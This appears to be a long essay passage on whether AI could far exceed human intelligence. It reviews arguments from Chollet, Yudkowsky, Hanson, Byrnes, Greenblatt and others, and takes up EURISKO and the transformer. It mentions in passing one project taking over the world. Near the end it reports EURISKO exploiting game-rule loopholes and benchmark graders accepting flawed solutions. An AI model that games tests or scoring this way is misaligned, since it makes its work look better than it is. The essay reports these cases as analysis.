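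The example of a dog that cannot play chess at any speed is a fair objection to a prediction that relies on speed alone. But it also supports the idea of levels, because it implies that chess requires something other than speed. A critic who accepts the example can still doubt that there are levels above the human one, but needs to explain why the levels would stop there.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) offers two replies to Walsh. An AI might develop better mental representations, and so think better as well as faster. Or somebody might copy a human brain in software, and the fast thinker would then be a person, who can already play chess and do research.

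Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, doubted the example. He thought a dog might learn to play decent chess if somebody could train it for thousands of years, since its brain is a neural network much like a human one. Some people who are missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain tissue is adaptable. Yampolskiy also compared the dog to an Intel 286, an old computer chip that is too slow to recognise live speech but could if it ran faster.

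The chip is a poor comparison because engineers can load a speech program into it, whereas a dog would have to learn chess. The dog's brain would need to form the right concepts and retain them, which Walsh doubts it could do. Evidence that human brains adapt doesn't settle this either. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten notes that people blind from birth may use part of the visual area for hearing, but hearing is something human brains already do. Yampolskiy is right that nobody can know without an experiment, perhaps on a simulated dog. Even if the dog succeeded after several thousand years, it would still be on a lower level in the practical sense.

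### Are humans already universal learners?

Hall asked whether there is a level at which a learning system can improve itself without limit, and called this hypothetical ability universality. Universality requires more than the ability to build an equal. A person might be able to build a machine as intelligent as a person, and that machine might build another, without either being able to build anything more intelligent.

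Hall treated this question separately from speed. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. The machine could do all of this without having any thoughts that humans couldn't have.

There are several arguments against universality:

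- All known animals have a ceiling on what they can learn, and humans may simply have a higher one.
- Early AI programs that tried to improve themselves, such as EURISKO, always ran out of steam.
- Every learner needs some assumptions about what it will find. Strong assumptions make it learn faster but restrict what it can learn, so any learner that is fast enough to be useful may be too narrow to be universal.

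Hall's main reply was that science overcomes these limits. One researcher may cling to a bad assumption for a whole career, but others will try different assumptions, and the community keeps what works. Hall saw no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. A machine that could imitate one human researcher could also imitate a whole community, so he concluded that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

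Someone might object that people can't notice the thoughts they are unable to have. Hall answered a version of this objection with the example of four-dimensional objects. Nobody can picture them, but mathematicians can represent them in other ways, predict their properties and get better at it with practice. The example shows that a limit on one mental faculty need not limit the whole mind, but not that every limit has a way around it. We should also expect a few centuries of successful science even if there is a ceiling on human thought, as long as it is still far off. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are truly general.

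If humans are universal learners, Hall argued, machines "will differ quantitatively and not qualitatively" from us, so there is no higher level of intelligence for a magic process to come from. An intelligence explosion is still possible, because a universal learner can by definition improve itself without limit. Hall expected it to be slower than many people feared, because it would need a whole community of AI researchers. He also wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would set off an explosion. That would put the threshold within the human range, but he had no measurements to support this.

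Yampolskiy gave a more mathematical reason for thinking the human level is special. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation a computer can. Such a person could work through a superintelligent program by hand and get the same answers. If the thesis holds, no program's answers put it on a higher level in the strict sense.

In practice this means very little. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person doing one operation per second by hand would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the brain's activity. The person might also have no idea what the calculation was about, just as a clerk can add up a company's accounts without knowing what the company makes.

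### Chollet's 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible, mainly because intelligence always depends on its situation. He denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He saw human intelligence as specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

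Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" include worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. He compared two ways of predicting a coin. One always gives heads a 73% chance, so it works well only for a coin with that bias. The other, Laplace's rule, bases its estimate on the earlier flips. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 100, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 7.8% chance of heads, while the fixed rule still gives 73%. Humans are more general still, because they also notice patterns such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. The theorem therefore allows some minds to be more general than others in our world, but it doesn't establish how far, if at all, a mind could exceed humans.

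Chollet doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and pointed out that children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human intelligence. On this view, nobody can make a mind much more intelligent without changing its body and surroundings. Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience, but saw no reason it would need a lot. He suggested that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days, and noted that people learn to fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did. He also argued that children always grew up around other people, so brains that could develop without them had no evolutionary advantage.

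Another argument in the essay is that if brains determined what someone can achieve, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that nobody thought solvable and take over the world, and they don't. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that humans are too similar for this to show much. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each of which half the population has. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species. Einstein had the same basic mental equipment as everyone else, but a machine could have different equipment.

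Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days. No human, not even John von Neumann, could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and beaten the masters. The example refutes the claim that the best humans mark the limit of what any mind can do, but it isn't clear evidence of a higher level of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, while a person who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. The program had more than fifty lifetimes of practice, in a game whose rules it could simulate perfectly.

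Chollet next argued that civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions, achieves what people credit to individual brains. He added that no human, nor any other known intelligent being, had ever designed anything smarter than itself. Yudkowsky asked why a machine with a larger and faster brain, direct access to its own tools and a talent for programming could not achieve more than civilisation does. In the online match "Kasparov versus the World", one chess champion beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves, so large groups don't always combine their intelligence well. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, calls Chollet's argument from history circular and judges that Claude Opus already exceeds its individual designers by many measures, such as being able to discuss Chaucer, pass a law school admission test and write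 code. This advantage is in breadth, which a large enough group of people would also have.

Chollet argued that self-improving systems always meet bottlenecks, and that science has advanced at a roughly linear pace even though it improves its own tools. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. He largely agreed about recent science but blamed its linear pace on human bureaucracies, without giving evidence that they are the main cause.

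Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, this means that about 2% of the work does not speed up. Even if he is right, that is only a tenth of the speed-up that the extreme version needs. The rest would have to come from better thinking or from removing the bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky answered many of these arguments by asking why they don't also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have an environment and bottlenecks too. This is a strong reply to the claim that an explosion is impossible, and he said he wasn't trying to make the whole case for an explosion. But a critic who only doubts that there is a level above the human one can accept this reply.

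### Making the ball rounder

Chollet made a different argument in March 2026, in posts quoted by the economist Noah Smith on Noahpinion. He described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He acknowledged that individual humans haven't quite reached the bound, and that machines will also have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he thought people can mostly get these from tools.

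In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post replying to Chollet, Alex Towell explains the ratio as the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into knowledge that it can apply elsewhere. This ratio does have a maximum. A perfect mind would do only 1.25 times as well as humans if humans extract 80% of what their experience could teach them, but 100 times as well if they extract 1%. So we can't tell how far intelligence could exceed the human level until somebody measures how close humans are to the maximum.

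Towell mentions that people score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test this kind of learning. But people wrote those puzzles for people to solve, so a perfect score would not show that a mind has reached the limit of learning in general.

Towell also used the no free lunch theorem against Chollet. If no mind is best at everything, humans can be close to the optimum only for the kinds of problem that shaped them. This is awkward for Chollet, who had used the same theorem in 2017 to argue that human intelligence is specialised. He could answer that the real world mostly contains the kinds of problem that humans are good at, but that claim would also need evidence.

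Towell's best point is that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves all 500. Towell thinks this is why people could not predict the shapes of proteins, which depend on many interacting parts, until they built the AI system AlphaFold.

This is a real disadvantage, but it is smaller than Towell suggests. Whether an odd number of 500 switches are on depends on every switch, and even 499 of them give no clue to the answer, yet a child can find it by counting. A person with a good procedure can often find a pattern without seeing all of it at once. Discovering the right procedure may be much harder, and for proteins the procedure requires far more arithmetic than anyone could do by hand. AlphaFold shows that a machine can pass a practical limit on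 human thinking, but not that a strict limit exists, because people designed it and could in principle repeat its calculations.

Smith accepted that Chollet might be right about individual minds but argued that AI could still transform the economy. One of his three reasons was that anybody with enough money can build more machines, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.

AI could learn skills that nobody can write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Making them takes countless small tricks, and no single employee knows them all. AI connected to cameras and sensors could learn such tricks in many factories at once and suggest new ones.

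Smith's third reason comes closest to a new level of intelligence. He suggested that there may be "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people to grasp but that machines can use. Language seems to be an example. Linguists tried for decades to reduce it to simple rules, and then language models learned to write like people, although nobody can fully explain how they do it. Smith wondered whether economics, turbulence or plasma might work the same way. If they do, machines could control things that people will never understand. He attributed this to machines' large memories and ability to handle huge amounts of data, so it would not require a new kind of reasoning.

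All three of Smith's reasons could support large gains from familiar causes, but they give less support to the extreme version, because factories, robots and new data take time to produce.

### How much room is there above humans?

Hutter examined the idea of an upper bound on intelligence more formally. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, a player with a perfect strategy would be as intelligent as possible, and a faster computer would not make it more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play would take too much computation, so players could keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

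For the real world, Hutter used a measure he had helped develop. It scores every agent between zero and one by its average performance over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real agents can only approach it. At face value, this rules out an intelligence explosion, because no score can exceed one.

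But small differences near the maximum can matter a great deal. Suppose one system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a task with 1,000 steps that must all be correct, the first succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and the second more than a third of the time. In Chollet's picture, the second system is only a slightly rounder ball, but it is far better at completing the task.

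Such effects don't turn every small improvement into an explosion. Hutter converts a chess program's score I into 1/(1 − I). Like the average time between mistakes, this value goes to infinity as I approaches 1, without an extraordinary improvement. A defender of the explosion therefore has to show that a small gain in score has large effects on research.

Hutter saw no good argument that humans are close to the highest possible level of intelligence, but could not rule it out. If they are close, he wrote, people could understand a society of faster machines by recording it and playing it back in slow motion, but if they are far below, slow motion would not be enough.

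### A theorem that takes a thousand years

Hall claimed that a universal learner can understand anything that any other universal learner can, "given world enough and time". The claim depends heavily on that condition. If an AI proved an important theorem, and a good mathematician would need a thousand years to follow the shortest proof, the mathematician could not understand it within a lifetime.

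Twenty-five mathematicians could divide the thousand-year proof among themselves and check all of it in one 40-year career, as long as each could take the results of the other parts as given. They would then know that the theorem is true, but none of them would understand the whole proof. To understand it, one person would have to live for a thousand years and still remember the early parts at the end. Notes would help if the mathematician could sum up each finished part in a short statement and then forget the details. If the parts had no short summaries, even a thousand years might not be enough without a larger working memory.

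If the mathematician lacks only time and memory, the theorem is not a counterexample to universality in the strict sense. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would have the same thoughts as the mathematician, but it would follow the proof in one year instead of 1,000.

A person's ability to understand the proof in principle has little bearing on how fast technology advances, because the AI can start using the theorem next year, while a human reader would finish in about the year 3026. The claim that humans are universal therefore does not rule out rapid change. It is more relevant to the charge of magic, because if speed and memory explain the whole difference between the AI and humans, the gains come from a familiar source and the usual bottlenecks apply.

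Real cases can be very different from this one. Smith mentions that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help understand the solution. Although the counterexample was hard to find, it is a set of formulas that anyone can follow and check with routine algebra.

### What would show a new level?

A machine can outperform people at a task without being on a higher level of intelligence. Bats interpret sonar better than humans and calculators are better at arithmetic, as Nick Bostrom wrote in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, but neither is on a higher level in general. A better test would be to give an older AI system more time, more memory and more copies, and see whether it can then solve the problems that a newer system can. The following invented figures show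 the two possible outcomes.

| Time per problem | Older system, if only speed is missing | Older system, if it lacks an ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40% solved | 40% solved |
| 10 hours | 60% solved | 46% solved |
| 100 hours | 80% solved | 47% solved |

If the newer system solves 80% in one hour, the middle column shows that it is about 100 times faster on these problems. The right-hand column suggests a difference in level, because extra time has almost stopped helping the older system. The evidence would be stronger if the same pattern appeared in many unrelated fields and both systems had the same information and tools. No finite test can establish a strict level, since the older system might still succeed after another million years.

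Some existing evidence looks a little like the right-hand column. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from early experiments that additional AI agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. This could be because the agents lack some ability or because they coordinate badly, as large groups of people often do. Naam acknowledges that there is less data than he would like. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to test whether one agent working alone for much longer stops improving at the same point.

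Another test is whether teaching can close the gap. The person of 1517 who couldn't see why an air conditioner would work lacked only knowledge, and could have learned why from a few lessons on gases. No amount of teaching would be enough for a chimpanzee. If an AI made discoveries that expert humans could not follow even with explanations, unlimited notes and years of study, that would be evidence of a level above ours. Finding the AI's messages or internal workings meaningless would not be enough, because, as Hutter pointed out, perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

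People can follow the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, so by this test it is not evidence of a strict level. It may be evidence of a practical one, since mathematicians failed to find a counterexample in 87 years. But the AI may have succeeded by trying far more ideas than they had time for. To find out, somebody would have to compare how many ideas the mathematicians and the AI tried, and how good those ideas were.

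## Whether one discovery could raise ability across the board

Even if machines can far exceed human ability, they might have to do it one skill at a time. A sudden jump is easier to explain if a single principle underlies most mental abilities, because whoever found it could improve all of them at once. Hanson doubts that such a principle exists. Yudkowsky and Byrnes have each given reasons to think that one discovery could greatly increase ability.

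### Hanson's thousands of modules

Hanson made the case against in 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. His argument has four steps.

1. "Intelligence" is just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. Doing a wide range of tasks well takes thousands of good modules, specialised parts that each do one kind of mental work.
3. The architecture, or overall design that connects the modules, matters much less than getting their details right.
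4. So there is no one place to improve intelligence. A project that wanted a far more intelligent system would have to improve thousands of modules.

If 1,000 modules matter equally, making one of them ten times better raises the average by only 0.9%. Doubling the average would take about 111 separate discoveries of that size.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which looks like evidence against step 2. Hanson replied that this would happen even if the modules varied independently, because every task uses many of them. If each task uses a random half of 100 modules, for example, any two tasks share about 25 of their 50 modules, which is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.5 between people's scores. So the pattern in test scores is compatible with a single general ability but doesn't require one.

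Step 3 rests partly on Hanson's experience. He worked in AI research for nine years, until the mid-1990s, and never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, in which he added that new proposals for architectures had become rarer and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. The passage makes fifteen such points in one paragraph. A reader complained that the works it cites make a much weaker case than Hanson's confident wording implies, and Muehlhauser agreed.

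Hanson also compared minds to economies. According to *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, notes by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was studying the risks of AI, he pointed out that Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but not over every other firm. If intelligence is divided as industries are, an insight in one area won't give an AI an advantage in all the others.

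Hanson thought it was a mistake to expect one project to invent a superintelligence. In his best-known analogy, someone in the year 1000 hears that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry, carries it into the town square and waves it about until everyone bows down. The picture is wrong because industry turned out to be thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

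Hanson was attacking a specific version of the intelligence explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes, within weeks, from losing to a single human with ordinary tools to taking over the world. Such a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, even though everyone else would also be using software to improve software. He told Open Philanthropy that he did not find a massive rise in growth rates implausible in principle. His argument could be entirely right and the strong version of the speed-up claim could still come true if thousands of firms improved thousands of modules at the same time.

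The argument's weak point is between steps 2 and 4. A mind could acquire thousands of modules through one learning procedure, and a better procedure would then improve every module. Open Philanthropy's staff found it more plausible that a small set of learning algorithms would produce an AI that might be very complicated than that a few insights would raise performance directly. Much of the dispute is about whether learning is itself a single skill. Hanson thought it was not, and wrote that to be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

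### Cascades, insights and human evolution

Two of Yudkowsky's five sources of sudden jumps bear on this dispute. His 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* defines a cascade as one development leading to another, and its main example is human evolution. Yudkowsky guessed that our ancestors' ability to model other minds improved their models of themselves, which made language possible. In his account, language led to politics, politics rewarded those who could outwit others, and wit then became attractive to mates. He admitted that the fossil record hardly shows the order of events. He argued that natural selection need not have sped up, because each improvement happened to bring another within reach.

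Farming set off a similar chain in human history. Settled farmers traded repeatedly, which led them to record debts, and those records led to writing. Food surpluses and cities also let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky thought this specialization was more important for the growth of knowledge than the larger population.

Hanson read the same evolutionary history differently. He thought human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that humans succeeded mainly because they could share what they learned. Open Philanthropy's notes link this view to Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that once people could pass on enough knowledge through culture, it accumulated far faster than genetic changes could. At first, this ability helped humans innovate faster without making any individual much better at most tasks.

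In both accounts, a small change in the brain can have enormous effects if it crosses a threshold. But neither gives much support to the idea that intelligence rests on a single principle. Yudkowsky attributed the human advantage to "a whole bag of design improvements", which is closer to Hanson's modules than to a single discovery. In Hanson's account, the decisive change was the ability to share knowledge, and computers have been able to copy information perfectly for decades. Hanson did think, however, that a large and varied community of AI systems might advance quickly through something like culture.

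An insight is a better candidate for a single discovery that could raise ability across the board. Yudkowsky defined it as a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. His examples include calculus and the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. When the ribosome first evolved, it could make a far wider range of proteins than the cell needed. He also imagined creatures without insight, which evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything the creatures encounter, and there is no selection pressure for them to evolve addition in general.

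A mind built that way would fit Hanson's description exactly, and a programmer who understood addition could replace hundreds of its modules with one. So having many modules doesn't prove that the work requires them. Still, every known insight has a limited range. Calculus helps with planets, bridges and electric circuits, but it doesn't make anyone better at negotiating. To raise ability across the board, an insight would have to concern learning itself. Yudkowsky also noted that nobody can reuse Newton's method of discovery to get a calculus twice as powerful, and then one three times as powerful. One great insight could therefore explain a single jump in ability, but not a continuing series.

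### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

In 2025, Byrnes made the most developed recent case for an insight about learning, arguing that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has yet found. His evidence is the human brain, whose folded outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts without any knowledge. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the rather small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with brains of this one design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which was obviously related to life on the African savannah.

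Byrnes replies to Hanson that nobody has to develop a new brain module for a person who wants to take up industrial design or operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot. Eight billion people have brains of basically the same design, and each can learn new tasks by practising them. Byrnes expects that one AI design could do the same.

Byrnes drew much more extreme conclusions about compute. He guessed that an AI as capable and as fast as a human could run on something like one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for large language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². A university department could afford to do this on ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would need a little over three weeks, which is close to his own guess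 of a couple of weeks.

Byrnes's follow-up post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), cites three estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance has halved every six to eight months. At that pace, a thousandfold saving takes five to seven years. Byrnes thinks a new kind of algorithm would bring that saving all at once.

Byrnes also thinks that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. The forecast *AI 2027*, which expects language models to reach superintelligence, puts the equivalent work at millions of person-years. Byrnes argues that language models gain their abilities quickly by imitating human text but slow down once they have absorbed what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so reaching the human level would be the hard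 part, and the same process would then carry it further. The whole transition might take anywhere from no time to two years, and it would not depend on recursive self-improvement.

Byrnes predicts something close to foom without relying on an unexplained process at a higher level of intelligence. His prediction depends on an unknown algorithm, but one that already runs in every human brain. Although he cannot say what the algorithm is, this answers the charge of magic much better than an appeal to methods nobody can imagine.

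### Why a simple core might still arrive slowly

Ryan Greenblatt wrote the fullest reply, in the comments on Byrnes's post. He granted that intelligence might have a simple core but denied that this would make progress sudden. He wrote that a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get from the basic idea to current systems.

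He also expected the first version of a new kind of AI to be bad. Researchers would probably combine it with language models and run it in large data centres, since a method 1,000 times less efficient than the brain can still be useful to a company with enough chips. Somebody with a much larger computer would therefore have a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

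Byrnes had compared his imagined system to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that needs a lot of training to reach the level of a skilled human and, in his view, very little extra work to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimated that in Go, ten times as much compute raises a program by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players, so going from a skilled player to far above the champion takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expected a tenfold increase at that stage to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. He put the gap at 5.5 standard deviations, which at the slower rate would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. A company could not get that much quickly without better algorithms.

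Another commenter argued from evolution that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations, because natural selection improves things in small steps and each step has to be useful when it appears. If there are 20 innovations, researchers who have found five might have a mediocre AI and years of work ahead. Someone replied that engineers who copy a modern steam engine piece by piece may get nothing to work until they add the last piece, even though the original engine developed gradually. This is a fair point about copying, but it applies less well to researchers looking for the principles themselves, because they can try out each one as they find it. The commenter who made the evolutionary argument also conceded that one of the 20 innovations might supply most of the value.

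Some readers doubted that the cortex is so different from existing AI. One noted that several recent designs for language models match the standard one without clearly beating it, which suggests that they have all reached the same limit and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the limit might come from the approach all these designs share. A third, who had worked on models of other brain regions, thought that the cortex does much the same thing as a language model and that the missing ingredients are elsewhere in the brain. In that case, developers could add them to existing systems.

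Byrnes's best evidence is still that people learn unfamiliar jobs with little practice. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas companies have trained self-driving cars on billions of miles of data. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, distances and other people. Byrnes accepts this, but points out that nobody can yet give a general learning program eighteen years of varied experience followed by 30 hours at the wheel and get a competent driver. This is good evidence that existing learning programs lack something, but not that the missing thing is simple or would run on a gaming graphics card.

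Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, in the same class as search engines, but since 2025 they have produced major results in mathematics. AI systems are therefore more likely to help find the next learning algorithm, and if they do, it would arrive in a world that is already changing fast. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He gave a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research.

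### EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tested whether a program could improve its own ability to improve. He had earlier built AM, a 1976 program that explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what was worth investigating. It rediscovered many known concepts and then faltered. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

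The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject to explore. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a program that did this. It stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic could examine and change other heuristics, including the ones that produced new heuristics. AM had made discoveries by altering small pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and because Lisp resembles mathematics, many of the altered pieces still meant something. But the same alterations turned a good heuristic into nonsense, so Lenat had to invent a new language. It spread each heuristic over dozens of labelled entries, so a small change usually gave a different but sensible rule.

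EURISKO's greatest success was in a war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 features with around ten possible values each, which allowed about 10⁵⁰ designs. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a reasonable fleet of 20 large ships. The program then changed the fleet, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. This took 1,300 hours of computing.

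EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly everyone else at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 giant ships. In a typical battle EURISKO lost around half its ships while destroying the whole enemy fleet. It won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had found, but EURISKO designed a completely different fleet and won again in 1982.

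Some of what EURISKO learned was general enough to survive the change of rules. One heuristic, to choose values that were nearly but not quite extreme, helped with both fleets. But Lenat went through the night's results every morning, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory. The program's discoveries also had little to do with naval strategy. Under the 1981 rules, a hit reduced a crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore built ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit reduced the crew to 100 and did no harm.

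The results were weaker in other areas. After 500 hours of mathematics, the program had considered about a thousand new concepts and kept 200, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of those 11 was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. When the program tried to modify the code that controlled its own operation, it always introduced a bug. Eventually it stopped finding improvements, even with Lenat's help.

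Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight. It changed its rules either blindly, as evolution does, or by following other simple rules, without understanding why a heuristic worked, so each improvement led to too few others. Lenat focused on the language in which the rules were written. Changes to a rule are useful only if that language fits the subject, so that a small change in the wording makes a small, meaningful change in what the rule does. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, considered this one of the main lessons of EURISKO. This fit becomes harder to maintain as a program runs, because the program builds new concepts from earlier ones, and the original language may not suit them. Lenat also came to believe that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much more, and he spent decades on Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense facts.

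On Yudkowsky's explanation, one missing ability held the program back, and a system that had it might keep going. Lenat's later work implies that thousands of facts were missing, which is closer to Hanson's view. EURISKO's record doesn't show which is right, because a program that understood nothing would have made the same mistakes whether it lacked one ability or thousands of facts. The record does favour Hanson in one respect, because the program's most general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them, hardly ever produced anything useful, and it usually did better by inventing a specific rule for each new situation.

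### What one architecture did for language models

Modern AI allows a better test of Hanson's third step. Until 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, neural networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Then researchers at Google published the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how much this and other changes contributed. They trained small models with and without each change, compared the compute needed to reach the same performance, and extended the trends to larger models.

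By their reconstruction, the best methods of 2023 needed 3,360 times less compute than an LSTM. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and the amount of training data, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else together contributed about 2.6. Most of the individual changes they tested saved less than half the compute.

If this is right, Hanson was wrong to think that architecture matters little. One design did more than all the other changes combined, and developers now use it for text, images and sound. The figures are less certain than they look because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation.

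The way the gain grew is more favourable to Hanson. At a fairly easy level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a harder level it needed 29 times as much. The advantage reached hundreds of times only at the enormous scale of 2023. So the benefit of the discovery grew gradually as companies bought more chips, much as Hanson had expected of progress in algorithms. The discovery also didn't let one project get far ahead of the rest of the world, because Google published the design and its competitors adopted it.

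This pattern counts against the idea of a brain in a basement, which would have no large computer to bring out the gain. Byrnes replied in a July 2026 note that such trends come from language models' heavy reliance on data and compute, and would not apply to an AI that learned as the brain does. If he is right, the history of language models can't support his view either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that gains of this kind can support an argument for or against a software-only explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

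Training methods also provide evidence that not every mental skill needs its own invention. Predicting the next word is a single task, but models trained on it learned to translate, summarise and write code. Epoch AI judged that reasoning training, another general method, drove the recent acceleration in capabilities.

### Skills added one at a time

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), by contrast, argues that AI systems are becoming good at whatever they practise rather than accumulating one general ability. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being able to work as a lawyer. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. According to Mechanize, a company that makes them, an engineer may spend a week building one environment to correct one observed failure. Reed suggests that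 nobody would need to add skills this way if the progress came from a few general principles.

AI models' abilities are still uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's capabilities index and led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering.

But adding skills one at a time need not be slow. Building 10,000 environments at a week each would take one engineer about 200 years, but 10,000 AI engineers working in parallel could finish in a week. Reed answers that they would not know what to build. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Programming is the major exception, because the code available online is the work itself.

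An AI that has never done a job also can't tell whether its simulated practice rewards the right things. Even in programming, Reed notes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark. He also argues that some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a product. An AI that improved itself in isolation would therefore get better at its own tests, but not necessarily at the job. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. EURISKO's crews of 101 are an example, because they worked brilliantly under the rules of the game but were useless for running a navy.

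Reed admits that part of this is guesswork and that the essay states its claims boldly. The argument is strongest against anyone who expects automated AI research inside a data centre to produce an expert in every field. It is weaker against Byrnes, whose imagined AI would also start out ignorant of most jobs but would learn them at least as quickly as a gifted person. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such a learner, since they would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. The brain evolved under such a range of problems. But the researchers would need only enough different jobs to test whether the algorithm can handle a new one.

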